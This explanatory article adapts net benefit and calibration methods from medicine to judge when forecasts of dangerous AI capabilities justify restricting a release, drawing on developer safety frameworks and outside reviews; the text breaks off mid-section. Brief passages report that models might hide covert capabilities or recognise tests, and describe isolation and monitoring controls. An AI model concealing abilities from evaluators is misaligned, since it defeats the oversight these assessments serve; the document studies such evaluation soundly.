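# Net benefit, calibration and when forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities should restrict a release

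## What a capability forecast triggers, and how net benefit scores it

Net benefit is a measure from medical statistics for evaluating rules that turn predictions into actions. It is the share of all cases in which acting was right, minus the share in which acting was needless, with the second share weighted according to the decision-maker's threshold for acting. Statisticians mostly use it to test whether doctors would do better if a risk model guided their use of biopsies, operations or drugs. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, make the same kind of decision before a release. They test the model, judge how likely it is to be dangerous, and may then limit who can use it or what it will do.

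### From a test to a restriction

A capability evaluation tests, before release, whether a model can do something dangerous, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. Some developers publish lists of the capabilities that worry them. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training (such as an undergraduate science degree) obtain and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. The policy lists safeguards for this capability, including automatic filters against dangerous use, exemptions for trusted users, bounties for people who find a way past the filters, and security controls.

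A test rarely settles whether a model has a dangerous capability. A high score on virology questions is some evidence that the model could help a novice in a laboratory, and a low score may mean only that the testers failed to draw the ability out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in its analysis of models that might act against their developer's intentions, acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and might recognise tests as tests more often than it believes. Somebody therefore has to judge what the evidence shows. Many of the report's judgments are in words, such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", which are hard to score afterwards because two experts can agree on "somewhat unlikely" while one means 10% and the other 40%. Net benefit needs a numerical forecast, p, which is the stated probability that the model has the dangerous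 capability.

A forecast triggers a restriction when the forecast probability, p, reaches the decision threshold, t, which is the probability at which restricting and not restricting are equally good. This threshold differs from the "capability thresholds" in Anthropic's policy, which are levels of ability. The decision threshold is a probability that a model has reached such a level. Two developers could agree on which ability is dangerous, yet one could restrict at a 5% chance that a model has it while the other waited for 50%.

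A restriction is any limit on deployment that a forecast triggers, whether delay, limited access, added safeguards or no release. Anthropic used more than one of these in 2026. In April it unveiled Claude Mythos but said it could not share it with the public because the model could become a powerful tool for hackers (The Straits Times, *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology*, 2026). Organisations such as the US government did have access (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). In June the company released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with guardrails that block responses in areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

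Once people learn whether a model really had the capability, the decision falls into one of four boxes. The statisticians' terms are in brackets.

| | The model has the capability | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast at or above t: restrict** | Justified restriction (true positive, TP) | Needless restriction (false positive, FP) |
| **Forecast below t: do not restrict** | Missed danger (false negative) | Unrestricted release of a safe model (true negative) |

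Missing a danger is clearly harmful, but a needless restriction does harm too, because it keeps a safe and useful model from people who would have benefited from it. It may also reduce safety. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development.

However, a restriction may have been the right decision even if it turns out to be needless. If forecasts of 30% are well calibrated, about seven in ten of the restrictions based on them will be needless, and the developer may still have been right to impose all ten. One outcome is therefore very weak evidence about whether a trigger is well chosen, so it makes sense to score a record of many forecasts and their outcomes.

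### The price of a needless restriction

The obvious score is the proportion of correct decisions, and it works badly here. If one model in ten is dangerous, a trigger that never fires is right nine times out of ten, and it misses every danger. Net benefit treats the two kinds of error differently:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1−t)

Here n is the number of cases in the record, TP the number of justified restrictions and FP the number of needless ones. The factor t/(1−t) is the odds at the threshold, and it is the number of justified restrictions needed to offset one needless restriction.

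An example shows why net benefit weights needless restrictions by the odds at the threshold. Suppose a developer's threshold is 0.2 and five models each have exactly a 0.2 chance of being dangerous. On average, one of the five is dangerous and four are safe, so restricting all five produces one justified restriction and four needless ones. The developer is by definition indifferent between restricting and not restricting at 0.2, so the good done by the one justified restriction must equal the harm done by the four needless ones. Each needless restriction therefore does a quarter as much harm as a justified one does good, and a quarter is the odds at the threshold, 0.2/0.8.

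Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, reason the same way about a man who would agree to a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not below. He is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. At a threshold of 10% the ratio is nine to one, at 5% it is nineteen to one, and at 50% the two errors count equally. The lower the threshold, the more harmful a miss is considered relative to needless action.

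Missed dangers lower the score even though the formula has no term for them. The number of dangerous models in a given record is fixed, so each one that the trigger misses means one fewer justified restriction to raise the score. At t = 0.2, missing one dangerous model lowers the score as much as restricting four safe ones.

Net benefit is measured in justified restrictions per case. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) compares it to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, and who has to convert one currency into the other before subtracting. A net benefit of 0.10 is as good as restricting ten models in every hundred, all of them dangerous. Many different mixtures of right and wrong decisions can produce that figure.

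The threshold t determines both which models the developer restricts and how heavily net benefit penalizes wrongly restricting a model, so the developer has to use the same value for both. If a developer restricts at 20% but scores the trigger with the odds for 5%, the score reflects different preferences from those implied by the 20% threshold. How to derive t from the losses caused by restriction and release is a separate and contested question.

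### Where the measure comes from

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast irradiation, traces the net benefit formula to the nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce credited a forecaster with a profit for each correct alarm and a loss for each false one. Dividing by the profit leaves one unknown, the ratio of loss to profit.

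The link between that ratio and a probability comes from medicine. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a cost-benefit analysis of treatment under uncertainty in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some 25 years later, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi listed the analysis's assumptions in a commentary, *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*: a patient either has one particular illness or does not, an effective treatment exists, and the doctor must choose whether to treat before knowing the diagnosis. The benefit is how much better off a sick patient is with the treatment than without it, and the cost is how much worse off a healthy patient is for having had it. Together they determine the treatment threshold, the probability of illness above which treating is the better choice.

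When net benefit is applied to AI, the dangerous capability takes the place of the illness, and the restriction takes the place of the treatment. The same assumptions apply, including that the treatment is effective, so the formula overstates the benefit of a restriction that fails to contain the danger.

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, reversed the argument by inferring the ratio of harms from the treatment threshold. Harms and benefits are hard to measure, but a patient or doctor can often say at what risk they would want treatment. An analyst can then score a prediction model using only that threshold, the predictions and the outcomes. Because people choose different thresholds, Vickers and Elkin repeated the calculation across a range of them and plotted the results as a "decision curve". They first applied the method to models that predict whether a prostate cancer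 has spread to the seminal vesicles.

### Two policies that need no forecasts

A trigger with a positive net benefit may still be a poor one. Forecasts are worth having only if they lead to better decisions than the two policies that ignore them, restrict-none and restrict-all. Restrict-none releases every model without limits, so it makes no justified or needless restrictions and its net benefit is always zero. Restrict-all limits every model, whatever the evaluations found. It restricts every dangerous model, but each safe model it restricts lowers its net benefit.

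The medical versions are treat-none and treat-all, and they can be hard to beat. Vickers and colleagues work through an invented study of 100 men with raised levels of prostate specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that can point to prostate cancer. Of these men, 25 have an aggressive tumour. A new blood marker flags 72 men, 22 of whom have an aggressive tumour. Using the marker would spare 25 men a needless biopsy but miss three cancers. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 0.164 for using the marker and 0.167 for biopsying everyone, so a doctor with that threshold should ignore the marker even though it carries information. At a threshold of 20%, the same counts give 0.095 for the marker and about 0.063 for biopsying everyone, so the marker is worth using.

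Current practice determines which of the two policies a forecast most needs to beat. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) point out in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that urologists routinely biopsy men with raised PSA but not men with low PSA, so a new test for the first group has to beat treat-all and a new test for the second has to beat treat-none. A developer that gives every new model a period of limited access already practises a form of restrict-all, so the benefit of forecasting would be that it could release safe models sooner.

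### Ranking models well and stating the right probability

Forecasts can be good or bad in two separate ways, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank dangerous cases above safe ones. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance. Calibration is agreement between forecasts and frequencies, so that about 30% of the cases given a 30% chance of being dangerous turn out to be dangerous.

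Suppose experts forecast the probability that each of ten models is dangerous, four turn out to be, and the threshold is 0.2. The table gives four sets of forecasts they might have made.

| Forecasts | Ranking | Calibration | Restricted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for the four dangerous models, 0.4 for the six safe ones | Perfect | Much too high for the safe models | All ten | 0.25 |
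| The same forecasts divided by ten: 0.09 and 0.04 | Perfect | Much too low for the dangerous models | None | 0 |
| 0.9 for the dangerous models, 0.1 for the safe ones | Perfect | Close | The four dangerous ones | 0.40 |
| 0.4 for every model | None | Exact | All ten | 0.25 |

The first three rows have the same ranking but lead to different decisions. Forecasts of 0.9 for the dangerous models and 0.4 for the safe ones separate the two groups perfectly, but all ten forecasts are above 0.2, so the trigger restricts every model. If the forecasts are divided by ten, the trigger restricts none. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make this point about a model for ovarian cancer in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Dividing all of that model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would be advised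 against advanced surgery.

The last row has the opposite fault. A forecast of 0.4 for every model is perfectly calibrated, since four of the ten are dangerous, but it doesn't help the developer tell which four. The developer ends up restricting every model, so the forecast gets the same score as restrict-all.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example, comparing two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of heart disease in a validation study of two million patients in the United Kingdom. The models rank patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. Anyone choosing on ranking alone would pick NICE Framingham, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the usual 20% threshold, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment and QRISK2 would select 110.

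### What "calibration-weighted net benefit" means

Net benefit already reflects bad calibration, because it depends on what happened to the cases above the threshold. But it doesn't show how much of a score is due to calibration. The first and last rows of the table have the same net benefit, yet one group of experts needs its numbers corrected, while the other needs better evidence about the models.

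"Calibration-weighted net benefit" is net benefit with the part due to miscalibration shown separately. It is not an established measure, and the name is a little misleading because the total is ordinary net benefit, with no extra weight. In *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, Hoessly (2026) splits net benefit into an enrichment term, which is the benefit the forecasts imply, and a calibration term, which is how far the outcomes depart from it. Hoessly offers this split as a way to explain and troubleshoot net benefit, and expressly not as a new metric. The weighted Brier score is a related measure that does include a weight. The ordinary Brier score is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, and *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) develops a version that accounts for how useful the resulting decisions are.

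These methods were developed in medicine, where there are many patients, fairly settled ideas about reasonable thresholds, and outcomes that a laboratory can usually confirm. Even there, Gouvernet and colleagues observed that people accept the underlying cost-benefit method more readily for decisions about populations than for decisions about individuals. A developer about to release a frontier model has far less to rely on. Can net benefit still separate a good trigger from a bad one when the experts are miscalibrated, the threshold is disputed, the past releases are few and related to one another, and the decision concerns a single model?

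## Defining the event, the restriction and the outcome to be checked

The hardest part of calculating net benefit is putting each past decision in one of the four boxes. Somebody has to judge, perhaps a year after a release, whether the model had the dangerous capability, and two people can disagree because they had different events in mind. A developer can avoid most such disputes by writing down five things when it makes the forecast: the event, who will check whether it happened, the deadline for checking, the exact restriction, and what would happen without it. The table shows an invented entry for a biology capability.

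| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | With its filters off, the model helps people with an undergraduate science degree complete a harmless laboratory task, chosen as a stand-in for weapons work, at least twice as often as people who have only web search |
| Date | Twelve months after the forecast, with the best tools and prompting methods then available |
| Checker | An outside evaluator, chosen before the forecast, with access to the unfiltered model |
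| Restriction | Filters on every biology conversation, including those of contractors and business customers, until the evaluator reports |
| Without the restriction | General release on the same day, with no biology filters |

The date matters because people keep getting better results from a model after its release. A model that fails a task in March may manage it in September with better tools, so whether "the model has the capability" is true can depend on the date.

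The last row is the easiest to forget. If the developer would otherwise have released the model with weaker filters, the restriction added only the extra protection of the stronger filters. If a competitor already sells an equally capable model without filters, restricting this one prevents little harm, yet the decision still counts as a full justified restriction. Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that its own models add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Its board and an oversight trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on this argument.

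### How developers word their triggers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all begin with capabilities. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is among the more precise. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic explains in footnotes that such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, that the specialists might number in the hundreds, and that the weapons could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline is useful for scoring because, without it, each new model would look less dangerous if its predecessors were already helpful.

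Anthropic's threshold for automated research is also numerical. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as doubling its rate.

*Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out OpenAI's two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Two people checking the outcome could reasonably disagree about how many systems count as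 "many". OpenAI also acknowledges that its other document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, may define catastrophic risk differently. A forecast about an OpenAI model therefore has to specify which document's definitions it uses.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly uses "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

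Anthropic does not state how probable a threshold crossing must be before it acts, and OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability gives no such probability either. Both developers have defined the event, at least roughly, but have not stated t.

OpenAI considers expected harm at a later stage, after a model reaches the High level. According to its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI then estimates how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place, and it does not deploy the model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report also considers expected harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic treats misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to stop. It breaks each part of the risk into the probability that the problem occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the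 fraction of that harm left unmitigated. Mowshowitz accepts this as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure the factors.

Anthropic rated the total "low", up from "very low" in February, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A rating like this cannot replace the forecast p. A 10% chance of an accident that kills 100 people and a 1% chance of one that kills 1,000 have the same expected harm, ten deaths, but the first accident is ten times as likely. The wording adds uncertainty too. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that attackers would be "unlikely" to get past their safeguards reliably, but the policy does not define "unlikely".

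### Who decides whether the event happened

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment plans. The officer also makes judgment calls about what the policy means. The people who choose the restriction therefore also make the final decision on whether the model crossed the threshold. This is a reasonable way to run a company but a poor way to assess forecasts, because the same people would be judging their own. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that company's framework for a similar reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

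Outside reviewers help, but how much depends on the terms of the review. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. Anthropic did neither. Still, if a developer ever uses such a power, the published record will be biased, because it will include only the verdicts the developer was willing to release.

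Developers also change how they define the events. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold twice and its threshold for novel weapons once. Mowshowitz thinks the new weapons wording is too narrow because it covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, not other ways it might help. He also expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

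Early definitions are often wrong, which is a good reason to revise them, but a developer can change its policy for future models and still score old forecasts under the old wording. Anthropic, for example, once planned stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and operate independently, then concluded that the level it had set did not call for them. In 2024 it also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because it thought they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed often. A developer can allow for better tests by fixing the event and the checker in advance and letting the checker use whatever test is best when the date arrives.

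### Safeguards for a danger nobody could rule out

When Anthropic dropped its preselected tests in October 2024, it also began requiring its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each capability threshold. If ambiguous evidence prevented them from making that case, the model needed stronger safeguards even though nobody had shown it to be dangerous.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters against weapons-related use and tighter security. It had not determined that the model could significantly help a novice obtain a biological or chemical weapon, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In June 2025 OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security controls as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

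OpenAI used the same reasoning for a more serious threshold in August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity for its forthcoming model Astra. The morning after reaching its conclusion, OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was acting because "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, moved testing into isolated environments with restricted network access, and set up monitors that could interrupt the model's risky actions. It also slowed the release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

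These may all have been good decisions, but they are hard to score because "We cannot rule it out" could mean a probability of 3% or 60%. If Anthropic's experts thought there was a 3% chance that Opus 4 had the capability, the company was acting on a very low threshold. If they thought the chance was 60%, almost any threshold would have led to the same decision. Asking the experts today what they believed in May 2025 would not settle this, because they now know a great deal about the models that followed.

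The exact restriction is also less clear than it looks. Anthropic calls the safeguards it added in May 2025 "ASL-3", but earlier that month it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The filters also did not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Anyone who scores "Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards" as a single restriction is therefore scoring something Anthropic only partly carried out.

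It can also be unclear whether an unreleased model has been restricted. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Mowshowitz suggests that the company may have built it for specialised internal work, may consider it too dangerous, or may not want to help competitors. For the purpose of net benefit, the decision counts as a restriction only if a forecast of danger led Anthropic to hold the model back.

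### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research caused a different problem in November 2026. Under the July version of its policy, the company considers progress dramatically accelerated if two conditions hold. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly to the research. Second, it must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold gain each year, the doubled rate would produce about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

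In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The company was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

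METR published two documents on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought that the public report had understated the acceleration and that those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. The other document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, covers the following months. Most of the METR team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. An index combining many benchmarks showed a rate 1.9 times the old one. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the figure could be anywhere from 1.1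 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its judgment.

On November 10 Anthropic declared in an amended S-1 (the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public) that the threshold had been met. It based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

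Suppose an expert had said in August that there was a 40% chance Anthropic would cross this threshold by the end of the year. If Anthropic's declaration settles the question, the event happened. If the event requires an observed doubling, METR's estimates leave it unresolved. If the event is that the July models had already crossed the threshold, METR says only that this is plausible. Much of the ambiguity comes from the words "or expect". They are sensible in a policy, because a developer should prepare for a dangerous acceleration before it arrives, but they make the company's own forecast part of the event. Anyone who used the declaration as the outcome would therefore be checking one forecast against another.

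It is also unclear which restriction the declaration triggered. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. For the automated-research threshold, it plans security research, central logging of AI development, checks on the models' behaviour, attempts to break its own safeguards, and risk reports with outside review. It commits to delaying a model only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Most of the planned measures do not limit deployment, and if crossing the threshold triggers nothing else, there is no restriction whose net benefit can be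 scored.

### When a restriction works too well to get credit

So far the forecast event has been a capability. Harm is the reason for restricting a release, but a forecast of harm is hard to check because a successful restriction prevents the harm. The record then contains a restricted model and no catastrophe, just as it would if the restriction had been needless.

In this example, ten models are restricted. Five are dangerous, and each of those five would cause a disaster if its restriction failed. The threshold is 0.45, so a needless restriction subtracts 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, times as much net benefit as a justified one adds. The table gives the net benefit if the scorer counts a restriction as justified only when a disaster follows.

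| How well the restrictions work | Disasters | Scored as justified | Scored as needless | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They contain all five dangerous models | 0 | 0 | 10 | −0.82 |
| They contain three of the five | 2 | 2 | 8 | −0.45 |
| They contain none | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.09 |

The score improves as the restrictions become less effective. A developer that relied on it would conclude, after ten restrictions that worked perfectly, that it should stop restricting models.

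Bail decisions raise a version of this difficulty. A judge wants to know whether a defendant would commit a crime or fail to appear in court if released, but can find out only by releasing the defendant. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues described this as the selective labels problem in 2017. The decision determines which cases have an observed outcome, or "label", and the cases without one are not a random sample.

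A judge may jail a defendant because of something seen in the courtroom that never entered the file. Jailed defendants may then be riskier than released ones who look the same on paper, so the outcomes of those released can't reliably fill in the missing outcomes. AI developers also act on evidence that outsiders lack, as the redactions in METR's assessment show. An unrestricted model may therefore be a poor guide to what a restricted model with the same public test scores would have done without the restriction.

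Lakkaraju and colleagues instead used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, so the lenient judges' releases show how defendants like those the strict judges detained behave when released. AI developers also differ in caution, and one company's open release might show what another company's restriction prevented. But nobody assigns models to developers at random, and there are far fewer models than defendants. A developer could also create the missing evidence by releasing some suspect models at random, but that would be reckless if the suspected capability were catastrophic.

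Missing outcomes affect some comparisons more than others. A trigger differs from the restrict-none policy only on the models it restricts, so comparing the two requires outcomes only for those models. It differs from restrict-all only on the models it lets through, so that comparison requires outcomes only for released models. When the event is harm, effective restrictions hide whether the restricted models would have caused it, so the developer can learn whether it released too much but not whether its restrictions were worthwhile.

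### Checking a capability with imperfect tests

The event in a forecast should normally be a capability, because a capability remains when a developer restricts access to it. An evaluator can still test the restricted model in a laboratory with its filters off. The definitions used here assume that the event is a capability.

Unequal testing can still introduce selection bias, because developers have more reason to investigate a model they restricted than one they considered safe. Medical researchers call this verification bias when doctors biopsy only the patients whose first test was positive. If released models get little follow-up, the dangers that the trigger missed go uncounted, and the comparison with restricting every model makes the trigger look better than it is. Giving every model the same later tests is fairest. If that costs too much, the evaluator can test a random quarter of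 the released models and count each danger found as four, although the result will be very rough with only a handful of releases.

Later tests can also be wrong. In June 2026 METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before its release, using 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to establish an upper bound. METR still judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. By August Anthropic was less confident in its own assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Tests can also overstate a model's abilities, since a model may pass a laboratory exercise that is easier than the real work it stands for.

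Even one mistake can reverse a verdict. Take the same ten restricted models, five of them dangerous, with the threshold still at 0.45. With perfect knowledge:

Net benefit = 5/10 − (5/10) × 0.45/0.55 = 0.50 − 0.41 = 0.09

Restricting the models was better than releasing them. Now suppose later testing finds only four of the five, so that the scorer counts the remaining one as a needless restriction:

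Net benefit = 4/10 − (6/10) × 0.45/0.55 = 0.40 − 0.49 = −0.09

Restrict-none now has the higher net benefit on the record. The result reverses because restricting has positive net benefit only when the share of restricted models that are dangerous is greater than t. The true share is 50% and the measured share is 40%, and t lies between them. If t were 0.2, restricting would have the higher net benefit with either share.

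If the evaluators know how often their test errs, they can correct for it. The share of models that test as dangerous has two sources, the dangerous models that the test catches and the safe ones that it wrongly flags:

Measured share = (true share × detection rate) + ((1 − true share) × false alarm rate)

Solving for the true share gives:

True share = (measured share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

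If the test detects 80% of dangerous models and raises no false alarms, the measured 40% becomes 0.40/0.80, or 50%, which again favours restriction. But if the test also flags one safe model in ten, the estimate is (0.40 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or about 43%, which is back below the threshold.

Nobody knows these error rates precisely, since measuring them would require a better test to compare with. But evaluators can calculate how bad the test would have to be to change the verdict. With no false alarms, a measured share of 40% corresponds to a true share of 45% when the detection rate is 0.40/0.45, or 89%. If evaluators believe the test misses more than about one dangerous model in nine, they should therefore conclude that the restrictions were worthwhile. Experts may be able to agree on whether the test misses that many even if they can't agree on an exact detection rate.

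Some cases will have no result, and evaluators can easily record these as safe by accident. When METR reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, it found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing response as negative. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

 

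An unresolved case should stay unresolved in the record. The scorer can calculate net benefit twice, once counting all such cases as dangerous and once counting them all as safe. If four of the ten restricted models prove dangerous, four prove safe and two remain unresolved, net benefit at a threshold of 0.45 lies between −0.09 and 0.27, so the scorer cannot tell from the record whether the restrictions were worthwhile.

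## Calculating net benefit and splitting it in two

Suppose outside evaluators have determined whether each model had a dangerous capability, and a developer wants to use the record of forecasts and outcomes to score its trigger. The table gives an invented record of 40 forecasts, grouped by the probability the experts gave that the model had such a capability. The event rate is the share of models in a group that turned out to have one.

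| Forecasts | Models | Average forecast | Dangerous | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or higher | 10 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Between 0.05 and 0.2 | 10 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Below 0.05 | 20 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the developer restricted the ten models with the highest forecasts and released the other thirty. Three of the restrictions were justified and seven were needless:

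Net benefit = 3/40 − (7/40) × 0.2/0.8 = 0.075 − 0.044 = 0.031

The total net benefit of 0.031 means that, for every hundred models, the trigger did about as much good as three justified restrictions and no needless ones. The experts expected half of the models they worried about most to be dangerous, but only three in ten were. The total does not show this error. Hoessly's decomposition does, and it takes only a few lines of algebra.

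### From counts to rates

Let s be the share of all models that the developer restricted, here 10/40 or 0.25, and let r be the event rate among those restricted models, here 0.30. Justified restrictions then make up a share s × r of all models, and needless ones a share s × (1−r). Substituting these into the formula for net benefit gives:

Net benefit = s × r − s × (1−r) × t/(1−t)

Putting everything over 1−t gives:

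Net benefit = s × [r × (1−t) − t × (1−r)] / (1−t)

The bracket multiplies out to r − rt − t + rt. The two rt terms cancel and leave r − t, so:

Net benefit = s/(1−t) × (r − t)

For the record above, this is 0.25/0.8 × (0.30 − 0.20), or 0.3125 × 0.10, which is 0.031 as before.

Since s/(1−t) is always positive, a trigger beats restrict-none exactly when r is greater than t. With ten restricted models and a threshold of 0.2, two dangerous ones are enough to break even. The record has three, only one more than that, and chance alone could easily produce this margin. If the record had only one, net benefit would be −0.031 and the developer would have done better to restrict nothing.

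In medicine, r is called the positive predictive value, the share of patients with a positive result who have the disease. Hoessly recommends plotting it beside the decision curve. At high thresholds, the net benefit of most models shrinks towards zero and differences are hard to see, but readers can still easily tell whether r is above t.

The forecasts themselves have dropped out of the formula. They decide which models the developer restricts, and after that only the outcomes count.

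### What the experts claimed and what happened

To bring the forecasts back in, Hoessly adds and subtracts the average forecast among the restricted models. Call this average f. Because r − t equals (f − t) + (r − f), net benefit becomes the sum of two terms:

Enrichment term = s/(1−t) × (f − t)

Calibration term = s/(1−t) × (r − f)

The enrichment term is the net benefit the developer would get if the event rate among the restricted models matched the average forecast. The calibration term corrects this for what actually happened. In the record, f is 0.50, so:

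Enrichment term = 0.3125 × (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.094

Calibration term = 0.3125 × (0.30 − 0.50) = −0.063

Net benefit = 0.094 − 0.063 = 0.031

If the experts had been right, five of the ten restricted models would have been dangerous and net benefit would have been 0.094. The actual net benefit was a third of that. The trigger still did better than restrict-none, which has a net benefit of zero.

Badly calibrated forecasts can therefore still be useful. Forecasts that are too high eliminate the benefit only when the average error is at least as large as the gap between the average forecast and the threshold. Here the error is 0.20 and the gap is 0.30, so some benefit remains. If the experts' average had been 0.35 and only 15% of the models had been dangerous, the error would still have been 0.20, but the trigger would have done worse than restrict-none.

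Hoessly gives an example in which every forecast is wrong. Half of 100 patients receive a forecast of 0.8 when their true risk is 0.9, and the other half receive 0.2 when their true risk is 0.1. The expected net benefit at every threshold is still at least as high as for treating everyone or treating no one. The forecasts are too close to 0.5, but they put patients on the correct side of any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8. Outside that range, they lead to the better of the two default policies, but the errors can still cause wrong decisions. At a threshold of 0.15, for instance, a doctor following the forecasts would treat everyone, including the half whose true risk is only 0.1.

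The factor s/(1−t) determines how much a given calibration error reduces net benefit. Hoessly concludes from it that miscalibration matters most when many cases are selected and when the threshold is low. But 1/(1−t) gets larger as t rises, so a low threshold increases the loss only by bringing more cases into the restricted group. If two triggers restrict the same share of models and their experts are equally overconfident, the trigger with the higher threshold loses more net benefit.

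### Exaggerated forecasts

The enrichment term depends on the probabilities the experts report, and they can report any probability. Suppose they had given the same ten models an average forecast of 0.9, with all ten still above 0.2. The developer would have restricted the same models, and three would still have been dangerous. The table shows the effect of this average and of some lower ones.

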